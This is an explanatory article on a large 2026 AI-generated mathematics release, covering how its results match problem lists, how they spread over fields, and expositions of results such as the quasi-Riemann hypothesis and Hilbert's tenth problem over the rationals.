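The last condition is that a computer program, which Epoch AI calls a verifier, can check the answer. The verifier tests a concrete object or an algorithm, not a proof. One such object is a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M<sub>23</sub>. As a result, the list leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and it leaves out most questions of the form "is this always true?". Epoch AI expects that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept.

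This list has no documented match in the October release, which its admission rule largely explains. As Leech and colleagues note, most of the results are general proofs, which provide nothing to run through a verifier.

The closest pair concerns Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists the problem of finding one with 668 rows. Family 179 addresses Herbert Ryser's 1963 conjecture that no Hadamard matrix with more than four rows is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous one shifted by one step. A proof of this conjecture doesn't help with the 668-row problem because it applies only to circulant matrices.

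The list also shows that a match or a missing match is weak evidence about OpenAI's sources. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer of access to the verifiers, so it had certainly studied these problems, and it may well have included them in the pool of 4,000. Buyers have to tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor if a verifier accepts a solution, so a success would have been hard to overlook. By contrast, several Erdős problems were solved, but there is no record of where OpenAI got them.

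### Lists for a single field

The *TCS500 benchmark*, by the computer scientists Koucký and Rozhoň, collects problems that were open on 1 January 2026 from 35 areas of theoretical computer science, and ranks the top 50, 100 and 200. Because the date is fixed, problems stay on the list after they are solved, which preserves the evidence of what AI achieved in 2026. This is useful because theoretical computer science has more families in the October release than any other field.

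A much older and shorter list comes from Irving Kaplansky, who made several conjectures about group algebras in the mid-twentieth century. Group algebras are number-like systems built from a group of symmetries. Giles Gardam refuted one of the conjectures, the unit conjecture, in 2021. According to 机器之心, family 196 in the release refutes the zero-divisor conjecture and family 197 refutes the direct finiteness conjecture, both with Lean formalizations.

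### Conjectures that belong to no list

Many of the famous problems in the release can't be clearly traced to a problem list. Paul Koebe published his conjecture on circle domains in 1908. Kurt Mahler's conjecture on the volumes of convex bodies dates from 1939, Hugo Hadwiger's on coloring networks from 1943, and Dorian Goldfeld's on elliptic curves from 1979. Catalogues may include these conjectures, but specialists learn about them from papers and from each other.

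Other questions are known to only a small number of people. Family 054 refutes Alexander Kuznetsov's proposed test for whether certain four-dimensional shapes have a simple parametrization. Family 187, "Snaky in 21 Maker moves", is about a game similar to tic-tac-toe in which one player tries to claim squares that form a snake.

This makes it hard to divide the 372 families by source. Counting only matches with well-known lists will miss results like these and make the release look more combinatorial than it is. Curated lists tend to contain questions that are short and easy to state. Conjectures in algebraic geometry or representation theory often need pages of definitions, so they tend to stay in papers.

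Left to Solve is so large, at 57,410 entries, that it probably contains a version of many of the October problems. A match there therefore shows little more than that the problem has a precise statement.

Adding up matches across lists overcounts them, because the lists overlap. The plane-coloring problem has one entry on Bloom's website, one on ProofAtlas and three on FrontierMath Erdős. Adding these together would count a single family five times, and that family leaves the original question open.

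### How the lists deal with solved problems

The maintainers have different rules for updating their lists, so the same problem from the October release can be marked solved on one and open on another. ProofAtlas freezes the ranks in each edition and marks recent claims next to the entry. It has separately dated status notes for only 148 of the 500 problems, and it says these are not a fresh review of the literature. Koucký and Rozhoň estimate the probability that each problem has a public solution. They label a problem "Public solution likely" above 90%, "Likely open" below 10%, and "Uncertain" in between. They also record the earliest public date of a solution, so readers can identify the problems whose solutions first became public on 6 October.

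Epoch AI adds a problem to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms the solution, and then retires the problem from the benchmark. Left to Solve lists recently solved problems and those with unverified claims of a solution on the same page.

*Erdős problems in the AI era* warns that a solution in Lean may appear in Bloom's database before the problem's status changes to resolved. A count of "open" Erdős problems from the weeks after the release could therefore include some whose solutions a computer had already checked.

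## How the results are spread over seventeen fields

OpenAI sorted the 372 families into 17 fields, and no field has more than 11% of them. 机器之心 reports the number of families in four fields, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* adds the number of manuscripts in two of these. The four fields have 144 families in total, which leaves 228 for the other 13, an average of about 18 each. The list of contents with abstracts takes up about 40 pages, according to *OpenAI倒了一座“屎山”，数学家正捏着鼻子在里面淘金* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅.

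The family numbers help fill in the rest, because they seem to be grouped by field. Computer science families are numbered 102 to 142, and combinatorics families 155 to 192. Number theory has 31 families, and family 32 is a result in algebraic geometry. In the table, "about" marks an estimate based on the numbering. The field names in those rows describe the known families and may differ from OpenAI's labels.

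| Family numbers | Field or fields | Families | Manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001–031 | Number theory | 31 | unknown |
| 032–069 | Algebraic and complex geometry | 36 | unknown |
| 070–101 | Analysis, convex geometry, metric embeddings | about 32 | unknown |
| 102–142 | Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 |
| 143–154 | Probably dynamical systems | about 12 | unknown |
| 155–192 | Combinatorics | 37 | 50 |
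| 193–284 | Algebra, representation theory, probability, logic, group theory, mathematical physics, quantum computing | about 92 | unknown |
| 285–376 | Operator algebras, topology, differential and symplectic geometry, differential equations | about 92 | unknown |
| All | 17 fields | 372 | 722 posted, three of them later withdrawn |

The estimates assume that algebraic and complex geometry ends at 069. The field then has 38 numbers for 36 families, so two numbers are unused. Numbers 123 and 163 are also unused, which brings the total to four, the difference between 376 and 372. If the field ended a little earlier, the other rows would be off by at most two families.

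Computer science and combinatorics together have 123 manuscripts, and the other 15 fields have about 600, or two per family. Computer science averages 1.8 manuscripts per family, so its share is 10% to 11% whether you count manuscripts or families.

The table describes the catalogue as of early October, and OpenAI has added to the repository since. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) links to a manuscript in the repository, dated 24 November, that proves a lower bound for matrix multiplication matching the upper bound in family 107.

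### What the shares measure

A field's share of the catalogue depends on how many of its problems OpenAI posed, how often the model succeeded, and which successes OpenAI published. The 40 computer science families could reflect a 20% success rate on 200 problems or a 4% rate on 1,000. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the pool of roughly 4,000 problems among the fields, so nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart.

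If a field has the same share of the catalogue as of the pool, the model did about as well there as it did overall. For computer science, that share would be 11% of the pool, or roughly 430 problems. The model did worse in computer science than elsewhere if the pool had more such problems than that, and better if it had fewer.

OpenAI also grouped the model's outputs and filtered them by importance before adding them to the catalogue, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI甩出722篇数学论文，奥特曼要让数字家“瘫坐”？* (2026). This filter could have removed more results from a field with many small, self-contained puzzles than from one whose open problems are mostly famous conjectures. If OpenAI grouped related theorems into one family in topology but into several in combinatorics, the two fields' counts would differ even with the same amount of mathematics in each.

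The release can be roughly compared with an outside list, the ProofAtlas ranking of 500 important problems. Theoretical computer science makes up 11% of both the ranking's entries and the release's families. Combinatorics, which ProofAtlas combines with discrete geometry, makes up 7% of the ranking but 10% of the release. Number theory and arithmetic geometry make up 23% of the ranking. In the release, number theory makes up 8%, or 18% if all of algebraic and complex geometry is included. So the release probably has proportionally less number theory than a list of important problems would. The model may have been worse at number theory, or OpenAI may have posed fewer questions about it.

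The counts do confirm how broad the release is. Combinatorics, the area of most earlier AI successes, has only a tenth of the families.

### Families that belong to more than one field

Some families fit two or three fields equally well, so the table partly reflects filing decisions. Fortnow's page puts 26 families from outside computer science and combinatorics under headings of its own. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families on prominent problems and sorted them into broad areas. Here is how four families come out:

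| Family | Place in OpenAI's numbering | *OpenAI Math Collection* | Xie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 004, Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals | Number theory | Logic and computability | Number theory and arithmetic geometry |
| 089, L1 embeddings of planar graphs | Near convex geometry | Metric embeddings and convex geometry | Not in the survey |
| 265, area laws in two dimensions | Near mathematical physics | Quantum computing | Analysis, dynamics and mathematical physics |
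| 376, computation in Navier–Stokes flows | Near differential equations | Logic and computability | Algebras, topology and symplectic geometry |

Families 004 and 242 are both about polynomial equations that no algorithm can decide, but OpenAI's numbering puts 004 with number theory and 242 among the logic results. Number theory suits the proof in 004, which relies on elliptic curves, though Leech and colleagues label that family "Number theory & computability". The result in 242 holds even when each equation is guaranteed to have at most one solution.

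In family 376, the object comes from fluid dynamics and the question from logic. The result is that a fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and is driven by an outside force can perform universal computation, meaning that it can imitate any computer program. A specialist in fluids would care about the force and how smooth the flow is. A logician would care that some questions about the long-run behavior of such a flow have no algorithmic answer, because an algorithm for them would also decide whether any given program ever stops.

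Family 089 concerns planar graphs, which are networks you can draw on a page without links crossing. Suppose each link has a length, and you want to give every node a list of coordinates so that the city-block distance between two nodes (the sum of the differences in each coordinate) is close to their distance through the network. Some distortion is unavoidable. The question was whether a single constant bounds the distortion for all planar graphs, however large. Family 089 gives such a bound, and another for networks that resemble trees.

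That is a theorem in geometry about objects from combinatorics, and its best-known use is in algorithms. Finding the smallest cut that divides a network into two well-separated parts is hard. An easier problem replaces the cut with a set of distances, which a computer can optimize quickly. City-block distances are weighted sums of cuts, so the embedding turns the distances back into an actual cut, which is worse than the best one by at most the distortion factor. Another family in the catalogue, number 117, is about a version of the same cutting problem and is listed under computer science.

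Some of Xie's groupings are stranger. Xie puts Family 221, which proves a formula from the physics of disordered magnets, with algebras and topology. Family 266, on mutually unbiased bases, a topic in quantum measurement, is grouped with combinatorics and complexity. Xie's headings are mostly a way to organize a long paper, so they aren't a considered objection to OpenAI's scheme.

The choice of classifier matters most for small fields. Fortnow's page lists nine families under logic and computability. Six of them are numbered consecutively, from 240 to 245, and the nearest families known to belong to other fields are 238 and 248, so OpenAI's own logic field probably has between six and nine families. Fortnow's other three, 004, 206 (on finite lattices) and 376, come from other parts of the catalogue. If OpenAI's logic field had six families, adding these three would enlarge it by half, while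 number theory would lose only one of its 31.

Computer science's share grows even more if the field is defined more broadly. Fortnow called his page a selection for theoretical computer science, and apart from combinatorics it includes 26 families on logic, quantum computing, metric embeddings, probability and representation theory. Counting all 26 as computer science would give the field 66 families with 138 manuscripts, and raise its share of the families from 11% to 18%. Few people would count them all. Representation theory, for example, is there because it bears on one approach to proving that certain computations are hard. But most computer scientists would accept the results on quantum circuits, so a figure of 12% or 13% is as defensible as OpenAI's 11%.

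### Logic

**The Partition Principle (family 244).** If you divide a finite set into non-empty parts, there can't be more parts than elements. The Partition Principle extends this to infinite sets. It can fail in versions of set theory without the axiom of choice, the assumption that you can pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. In some of these versions, if you divide the real numbers by putting two in the same part whenever their difference is a fraction, you get more parts than there are real numbers.

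The axiom of choice implies the Partition Principle, which says that a set can't be divided into more parts than it has elements, because choosing one element from each part matches the parts with distinct elements of the set. The open question was whether the Partition Principle also implies the axiom of choice, and the result in family 244 is that it does not.

Logicians prove that one principle doesn't imply another by constructing a mathematical universe in which the first is true and the second is false. A standard method is to add new sets to an existing universe and then keep only those with enough symmetry, which removes the sets that would provide the required choices. But removing those sets also tends to break the Partition Principle, which has to hold for every set in the new universe.

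Asaf Karagila, a set theorist who specializes in the axiom of choice, had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution but isn't sending it. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (Karagila, 2026), he calls the problem more than a century old and says he couldn't work out the strategy of OpenAI's manuscript from a brief look, which he can normally do with papers in his own area. He found the terminology slightly wrong and some of the lemmas strange. He didn't examine the accompanying Lean code, which he describes as enormous. His complaint is about whether anyone can learn from the paper, and he doesn't identify an error in it.

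**The Turing degrees (family 241).** Some problems that no algorithm can solve are harder than others. If a device that solved problem A would let you solve problem B, then B is no harder than A. Two problems have the same Turing degree if each is no harder than the other. Logicians have studied the resulting order of degrees since the 1940s. It is extremely complicated, with uncountably many degrees and many incomparable pairs.

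Logicians had long asked whether you could rearrange the Turing degrees without disturbing their order, as you can reflect a symmetrical figure without changing its shape. An order with no such rearrangement is called rigid. The title of family 241 is "Rigidity of the Turing degrees", so the answer is that no rearrangement exists, and no two degrees play interchangeable roles. Earlier work had come close by showing that any rearrangement would have to leave all sufficiently high degrees in place.

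### Probability

**The Thorp shuffle (family 238).** Edward Thorp described this shuffle in 1973. In each round, the dealer cuts a deck of *n* cards exactly in half, then flips a coin to decide which half's first card goes down first. The dealer puts down both first cards in that order, does the same with the second card of each half, and so on to the end. The question is how many rounds it takes until all orders of the deck are almost equally likely.

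Counting the possible orders gives a lower limit on the number of rounds. Each round uses *n*/2 coin flips, so *t* rounds can produce at most 2<sup>*tn*/2</sup> different orders. A deck has *n*! orders, and the base-2 logarithm of *n*! is roughly *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. You therefore need about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds before every order is possible. Using the exact value of 52!, a 52-card deck needs at least nine rounds.

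It took much longer to prove that close to this many rounds are also enough. According to *Mixing Time of the Random-Pair Monte Shuffle* (Mironov, 2026), Ben Morris gave the first bound of this general kind, a multiple of (log *n*)<sup>44</sup>, and by 2013 he had reduced the exponent to 3. Family 238 reduces it to 1, which makes the bound the best possible up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants, the three bounds for a deck of 1,024 cards, where log<sub>2</sub> *n* is 10, are 10<sup>44</sup>, 1,000 and 10 rounds.

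Another paper from the same month, *A subquadratic upper bound for the mixing time of the Thorp shuffle* (2026), proves a bound that grows more slowly than (log *n*)<sup>2</sup>. Its author did part of the work at AxiomMath AI and had substantial help from ChatGPT. The bound clearly improves on (log *n*)<sup>3</sup>, but the result in family 238 is stronger.

The problem matters in cryptography because you can follow one card through a Thorp shuffle without tracking the others. Encryption schemes can use this to turn 16-digit payment card numbers, for example, into other 16-digit numbers. The coin flips must stay secret, but an observer can know which positions the shuffle pairs.

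Mironov has already built on this line of work, with help from GPT-6 Astra. Each step of his shuffle uses a publicly known, randomly chosen pair of positions and a secret coin flip that decides whether to swap the two cards there. He proved that the shuffle needs 2*n* log *n* steps (with the natural logarithm), give or take a constant multiple of *n*. If the positions were also secret, half as many steps would be enough. The exact constant is not known for the Thorp shuffle, where OpenAI's result gives only the rate of growth.

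**Random SAT (family 235).** A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. In 3-SAT, each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have the value given. As more conditions are added to a random list, it changes abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. For 3-SAT, experiments put this change near 4.27 conditions per variable.

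Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that the change becomes sharper as the number of variables grows. They couldn't rule out that its location keeps drifting, which would mean there is no single threshold. Later work settled this for problems with enough variables in each condition, but not for 3-SAT. The title of family 235, "Limiting random SAT thresholds, sharp variance and computability", suggests a proof that the location converges and that a program can calculate the limit to any desired accuracy. Many computer scientists would count this result, too, as part of their field.

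### Analysis

**The Kakeya problem (family 074).** In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle needs to turn around completely in the plane. The related Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero area, or zero volume in higher dimensions, but the conjecture says it must have the same dimension as the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this in three dimensions, and Wang received a Fields Medal in July 2026 for that work.

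The two parts of Family 074 prove the conjecture in four dimensions and a stronger "maximal" version in three. The maximal version replaces the segments with thin tubes and bounds how much tubes in different directions can overlap. This bound implies the statement about dimension and also gives numerical estimates that analysts can use in work on waves and Fourier series. Xie traces the three-dimensional argument to a study of the worst possible arrangements of tubes, which a bound from information theory then excludes.

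Neither part of family 074 had a Lean proof in the October release, so the family is less certain than the two results below. The four-dimensional part also became less important within three weeks, because on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (Pearl 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*).

**Mahler's conjectures (family 087).** Every convex body around the origin has a dual body, which gets smaller as the original gets larger, so the product of the two volumes depends on the body's shape but not its size. In the plane, a square of side 2 has area 4 and its dual is a diamond of area 2, so the product is 8. A disc of any radius gives π<sup>2</sup>, about 9.87. Kurt Mahler conjectured in 1939 that among symmetric bodies in *n* dimensions the product is never below the value for a cube, 4<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!. For bodies that need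 not be symmetric, he expected the minimum to be the value for a simplex, the *n*-dimensional version of a triangle. In the plane, that value is 6.75.

The symmetric case in three dimensions was proved only in 2020. According to 机器之心, family 087 proves both the symmetric and general versions in every dimension and identifies all the shapes that reach the minimum. It also reports a Lean formalization for the family, but Xie, who inspected only some of that part of the repository, lists one only for the symmetric version. The general version therefore most needs careful checking.

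**Koebe's conjecture (family 071).** A conformal map stretches a region but preserves angles. Paul Koebe conjectured that a conformal map can turn any region of the plane into one whose boundary consists only of circles and single points. 机器之心 reports that the family proves that such a map exists, with a Lean formalization. The proof doesn't establish that the resulting region is unique. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture first for regions with finitely many holes and then for those with countably many. The hard case was a region with uncountably many boundary pieces, which can crowd together in complicated ways.

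### Mathematical physics and quantum computing

**Area laws (family 265).** In a large grid of quantum particles, a square block with 100 particles on each side contains 10,000 particles, but only about 400 of them lie along its edge. Suppose each particle interacts only with its neighbors and the grid is in its lowest-energy state. Under an area law, the entanglement between the block and everything else then grows with the edge rather than with the interior, as it would for a typical quantum state.

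Physicists expect an area law whenever there is a gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to disturb the lowest state. Matthew Hastings proved it for one-dimensional chains in 2007. Later proofs for two-dimensional grids needed extra assumptions, such as that smaller patches of the grid also have a gap. Xie describes the result in family 265 as an area law "from a global gap", so a gap for the whole system is enough.

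The theorem is of practical interest for simulation. A general state of 10,000 particles has too many coefficients to write down. A tensor network replaces them with a grid of small tables, and it works well only if entanglement across each boundary is limited. Family 265 covers tensor networks too. Applying the theorem requires knowing that the system has a gap, which can be very hard to prove. Family 268 deals with a famous case, the gap that Duncan Haldane predicted in the 1980s for certain chains of magnetic particles.

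**Parity and shallow quantum circuits (family 274).** The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary computer finds it by going through the string once. In the early 1980s, computer scientists proved that a circuit can't compute parity if it has a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and only polynomially many gates. A single gate in these circuits may take the AND or OR of any number of bits.

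QAC0 is the quantum version of this class. Its circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and they can perform any operation on a single quantum bit and an AND-like operation on arbitrarily many. Family 274 proves that these circuits can't compute parity either, which had been an open question since the late 1990s. The old proofs don't carry over because they set some of the inputs to fixed values and show that the circuit then becomes simple. Quantum gates can spread information among the remaining bits in ways that fixing inputs doesn't undo.

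The answer also implies that QAC0 circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, can't perform "fan-out", which copies one classical bit onto arbitrarily many others. Cristopher Moore showed in 1999 that a shallow quantum circuit of this kind could compute parity if and only if it could perform fan-out. Ordinary circuits perform fan-out by splitting a wire.

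## Number theory, algebra and geometry

The most famous old problems in the October release, and some of its least-checked proofs, are in number theory and algebraic geometry. OpenAI published results on the Riemann zeta function, Hilbert's tenth problem, elliptic curves and the Hodge conjecture. Of these, only the zeta function result came with a Lean formalization.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis (family 003)

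The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another one. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, and a standard method extends the function to every other *s* except 1. Its zeros are the inputs at which the value is 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. All the others lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these nontrivial zeros all lie on the center line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

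Riemann also found a formula connecting the zeros to the primes. It starts with a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to *x* and corrects it with one wave for each zero. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows about as fast as *x*<sup>β</sup>. Zeros near the right edge of the strip would therefore make the distribution of the primes much less regular than zeros on the center line.

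Mathematicians have known since 1896 that there are no zeros on the right edge. Later work ruled out zeros in a thin region next to the edge, but that region narrows with height. Nobody could rule out zeros in a vertical band of constant width along the edge, however thin. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that such a zero-free band exists.

Family 003 proves that no nontrivial zeros have real part greater than 7/8. Because these zeros are symmetric about the center line of the strip, none have real part less than 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. The theorem does not rule out zeros with real part exactly 7/8.

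As a result, the estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes below 10<sup>80</sup>, and the error in estimating that count is at most 10<sup>70</sup>, or one part in 50 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to about 10<sup>40</sup>. Earlier bounds eventually exceed *x* raised to any fixed power below 1, even *x*<sup>0.999999</sup>.

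The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a fixed number. Mathematicians use them to prove, for example, that primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. One of these functions could in principle have had a Siegel zero, a real zero extremely close to 1. Almost all primes up to some very large size would then have fallen into half of the possible remainders. Because mathematicians could not rule out such zeros, many theorems in number theory contained constants that nobody could calculate. Family 003 rules out Siegel zeros because they would lie to the right of 7/8.

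Another consequence, according to Xie, is Vinogradov's conjecture that the least nonresidue of a prime *p* grows more slowly than any positive power of *p*. The least nonresidue is the smallest positive integer that is never the remainder when a square number is divided by *p*. For 23 it is 5, because square numbers can leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not 5.

#### How the proof works

The proof uses the larger number system formed by adding √−3 to the fractions. That system's zeta function is the ordinary one multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function. The L-function is never infinite, so it can't cancel a zero of the ordinary zeta function. Every such zero is therefore also a zero of the product, and it is enough to study the product.

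The larger system also contains the cube roots of 1, so the proof can use the cubic theta function, a highly symmetrical function that Kubota and Patterson studied in the 1970s. Liu (2026) explains in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* that the main step is to describe one average of this function's coefficients in two ways. The function's symmetry gives a direct upper bound on the average. A second calculation writes the same average in terms of 1/*L*, where *L* is one of the functions whose zeros the paper studies.

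1/*L* is infinite wherever *L* is zero. If some of these functions had zeros to the right of 7/8, there would be a vertical line marking how far right the zeros reach. The direct bound, together with estimates for the leftover terms, shows that 1/*L* stays finite even slightly to the left of this line. No zeros can then lie close to the line, which contradicts how it was chosen.

The argument first shows that there are no zeros to the right of 11/12, then uses this to lower the bound to 7/8. Liu points out that the first step can't simply be dropped, because an estimate in the second holds only if the zeros lie to the left of 11/12.

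#### What specialists made of it

In a digest published on 8 October and quoted by Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for it.

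Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) includes assessments from two of the mathematicians whose techniques the proof uses. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof introduces no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would need them.

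The Lean formalization covers the theorem for the zeta function, Dirichlet L-functions and the related functions over the larger number system, but not the applications later in the manuscript. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake in the wording.

Other people soon modified the proof. Liu's preprint, dated 10 October, four days after the release, improves the constant 7/8 slightly by adjusting the proof's parameters. It also shows that no further adjustment within the same system of estimates can do better. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds another estimate and improves the constant a little more. The proof in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (2026) is meant to be shorter and more readable. It replaces √−3 with √−1 and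 shows that a much narrower strip is free of zeros.

| Source | No zeros to the right of | Share of the strip cleared |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* | 599/600 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, human-edited companion manuscript | 11/12 | 16.7% |
| OpenAI, main manuscript | 7/8 | 25% |
| Liu | 0.874957 | 25.009% |
| *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* | 0.8748867 | 25.023% |

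#### The full Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, about six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that Alpöge had also proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. For all these functions the 7/8 is now 1/2, the best possible value.

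Some of the work that built on family 003 is no longer needed. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 theorem to bound a constant that is at most 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had already proved that the constant isn't negative, so it is now known to be exactly 0.

Other parts of family 003 are still of interest because the theorem also covers Hecke L-functions of finite order over the number field Q(√−3), most of which are not Dirichlet L-functions. For example, the zeta function of the number field generated by the cube root of 2 is the ordinary zeta function times one of these Hecke L-functions. The Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function and for Dirichlet L-functions doesn't locate the zeros of the Hecke factor, so a bound near 7/8 may still be the best available for it.

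*Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports a wider extension, in which Cureton and Thorner used an AI system, AxiomProver, to prove a quasi-Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function of every number field. A number field is a system formed by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The paper uses their theorem to improve its error terms. This supports Radziwiłł's point, because such applications often need only some fixed band without zeros, and a wider band just gives better exponents.

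The main reason to keep reading family 003 is probably its argument. Number theorists have worked through its 199 pages. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the November proof, but according to Romero it came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein has since checked a far shorter version, but it is 76,000 lines of Lean code.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals (family 004)

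Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem, which completed work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, shows that no such algorithm exists. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm for solutions in fractions, which is a different problem because some equations, such as 2*x* = 1, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

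The obvious plan was to derive the result for fractions from this theorem. Suppose an equation in *t* and some extra unknowns has a solution in fractions exactly when *t* is a whole number. Adding a copy of it for each unknown in any other equation would force those unknowns to be whole numbers. An algorithm that decides whether equations have solutions in fractions could then decide the same question for whole numbers, which Matiyasevich had shown to be impossible.

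Nobody could find an equation that has a solution exactly when *t* is a whole number. In 2016 Koenigsmann found one that has a solution exactly when *t* is *not* a whole number (recounted in Sun 2026, *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*). That doesn't help, because an equation can't express that another equation has no solution. There was also reason to think the search was hopeless, because Barry Mazur had made a conjecture about the shape of solution sets which would imply that no such equation exists.

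OpenAI's 62-page proof does without the missing equation. Imagine a device that can tell you whether any given equation has a solution in fractions. To find out whether a polynomial *f* is zero for some choice of whole numbers, you alternate between two searches, as Xie describes:

1. Try the combinations of whole numbers one by one. If one of them makes *f* zero, stop and answer yes.
2. Give the device larger and larger finite sets of conditions, all of which fractions could satisfy if *f* had a whole-number zero. If the device finds that a set has no solution, stop and answer no.

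The hard part is showing that the procedure always stops. If it didn't, every finite set of conditions would have a solution in fractions. The compactness theorem of logic would then give a solution to all the conditions at once in an enlarged number system, which may contain infinitely large "whole numbers".

The conditions exclude these by tying each unknown to a multiple of a point on an elliptic curve. Such a curve consists of the solutions of an equation like *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*, and a rule for adding two of its points gives a third. The number of digits in the coordinates of the *n*th multiple grows like *n*<sup>2</sup>. The other conditions allow it to grow only in proportion to *n*, so *n* can't be infinitely large. The unknowns are therefore ordinary whole numbers that make *f* zero, and the search through the combinations would have found them.

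The device would therefore let you solve the whole-number problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, so no algorithm can do what the device does. According to Xie, this remains true even for equations of degree at most 4. Each run uses the device finitely many times, but the proof gives no limit on how many.

Family 004 has no Lean formalization. It relies on two manuscripts, "A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion" and "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2". The second is about which symmetries of algebraic numbers come from modular forms, the functions that Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's last theorem. Xie says the second manuscript's main outside input is a preprint that Thorne posted in August 2026. The part of the manuscript needed for Hilbert's tenth problem relies on that preprint, so a mistake there could also leave a gap in the proof of undecidability.

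Specialists are nevertheless using the result. In October, Sun showed that no algorithm can handle all equations with 38 unknowns. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) treats the theorem as proved and studies the same question after adding √2, √3 or √6 to the fractions. *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) and *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (2026) cite OpenAI's proof along with both supporting manuscripts. These papers are moderately good evidence that the proof is correct, since people who build on a theorem have a reason to look for errors in it, though they may not check every step.

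In November, Sun (2026) made the largest advance since the release. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* gives an equation of the kind that OpenAI's proof had avoided. The equation has 26 unknowns besides *t*, or 16 if the *abc* conjecture is true. It makes the original plan work, because Matiyasevich's theorem then gives the result for fractions directly. Sun's theorem also contradicts Mazur's conjecture, while OpenAI's proof did not.

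### Elliptic curves (families 002 and 006)

The points on an elliptic curve whose coordinates are fractions can all be built by applying the addition rule to a finite number of starting points. The rank is the number of independent starting points that have infinitely many different multiples. A curve with rank 0 has only finitely many points whose coordinates are fractions. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

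The Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates the rank to numbers that are easier to compute. For each prime *p*, these are the numbers of solutions to the curve's equation when only remainders after division by *p* are kept. These counts define the curve's L-function. The conjecture is that the rank equals the order of vanishing of this function at *s* = 1, and that an exact formula gives the first nonzero coefficient of its Taylor series there.

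Families 002 and 006 are about quadratic twists. The twists of *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x* are the curves *dy*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*, one for each whole number *d* without a repeated prime factor. For positive *d*, the twist has infinitely many points whose coordinates are fractions exactly when *d* is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 works for *d* = 6, and the one with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 works for *d* = 5. Fermat proved that no such triangle exists for *d* = 1.

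According to 机器之心, the two families together prove the full formula for almost all quadratic twists of every elliptic curve over the rationals. "Almost all" means that the proportion of values of *d* up to a given limit for which the formula holds approaches 100% as the limit grows. There may still be infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many squares even though almost all whole numbers are not squares.

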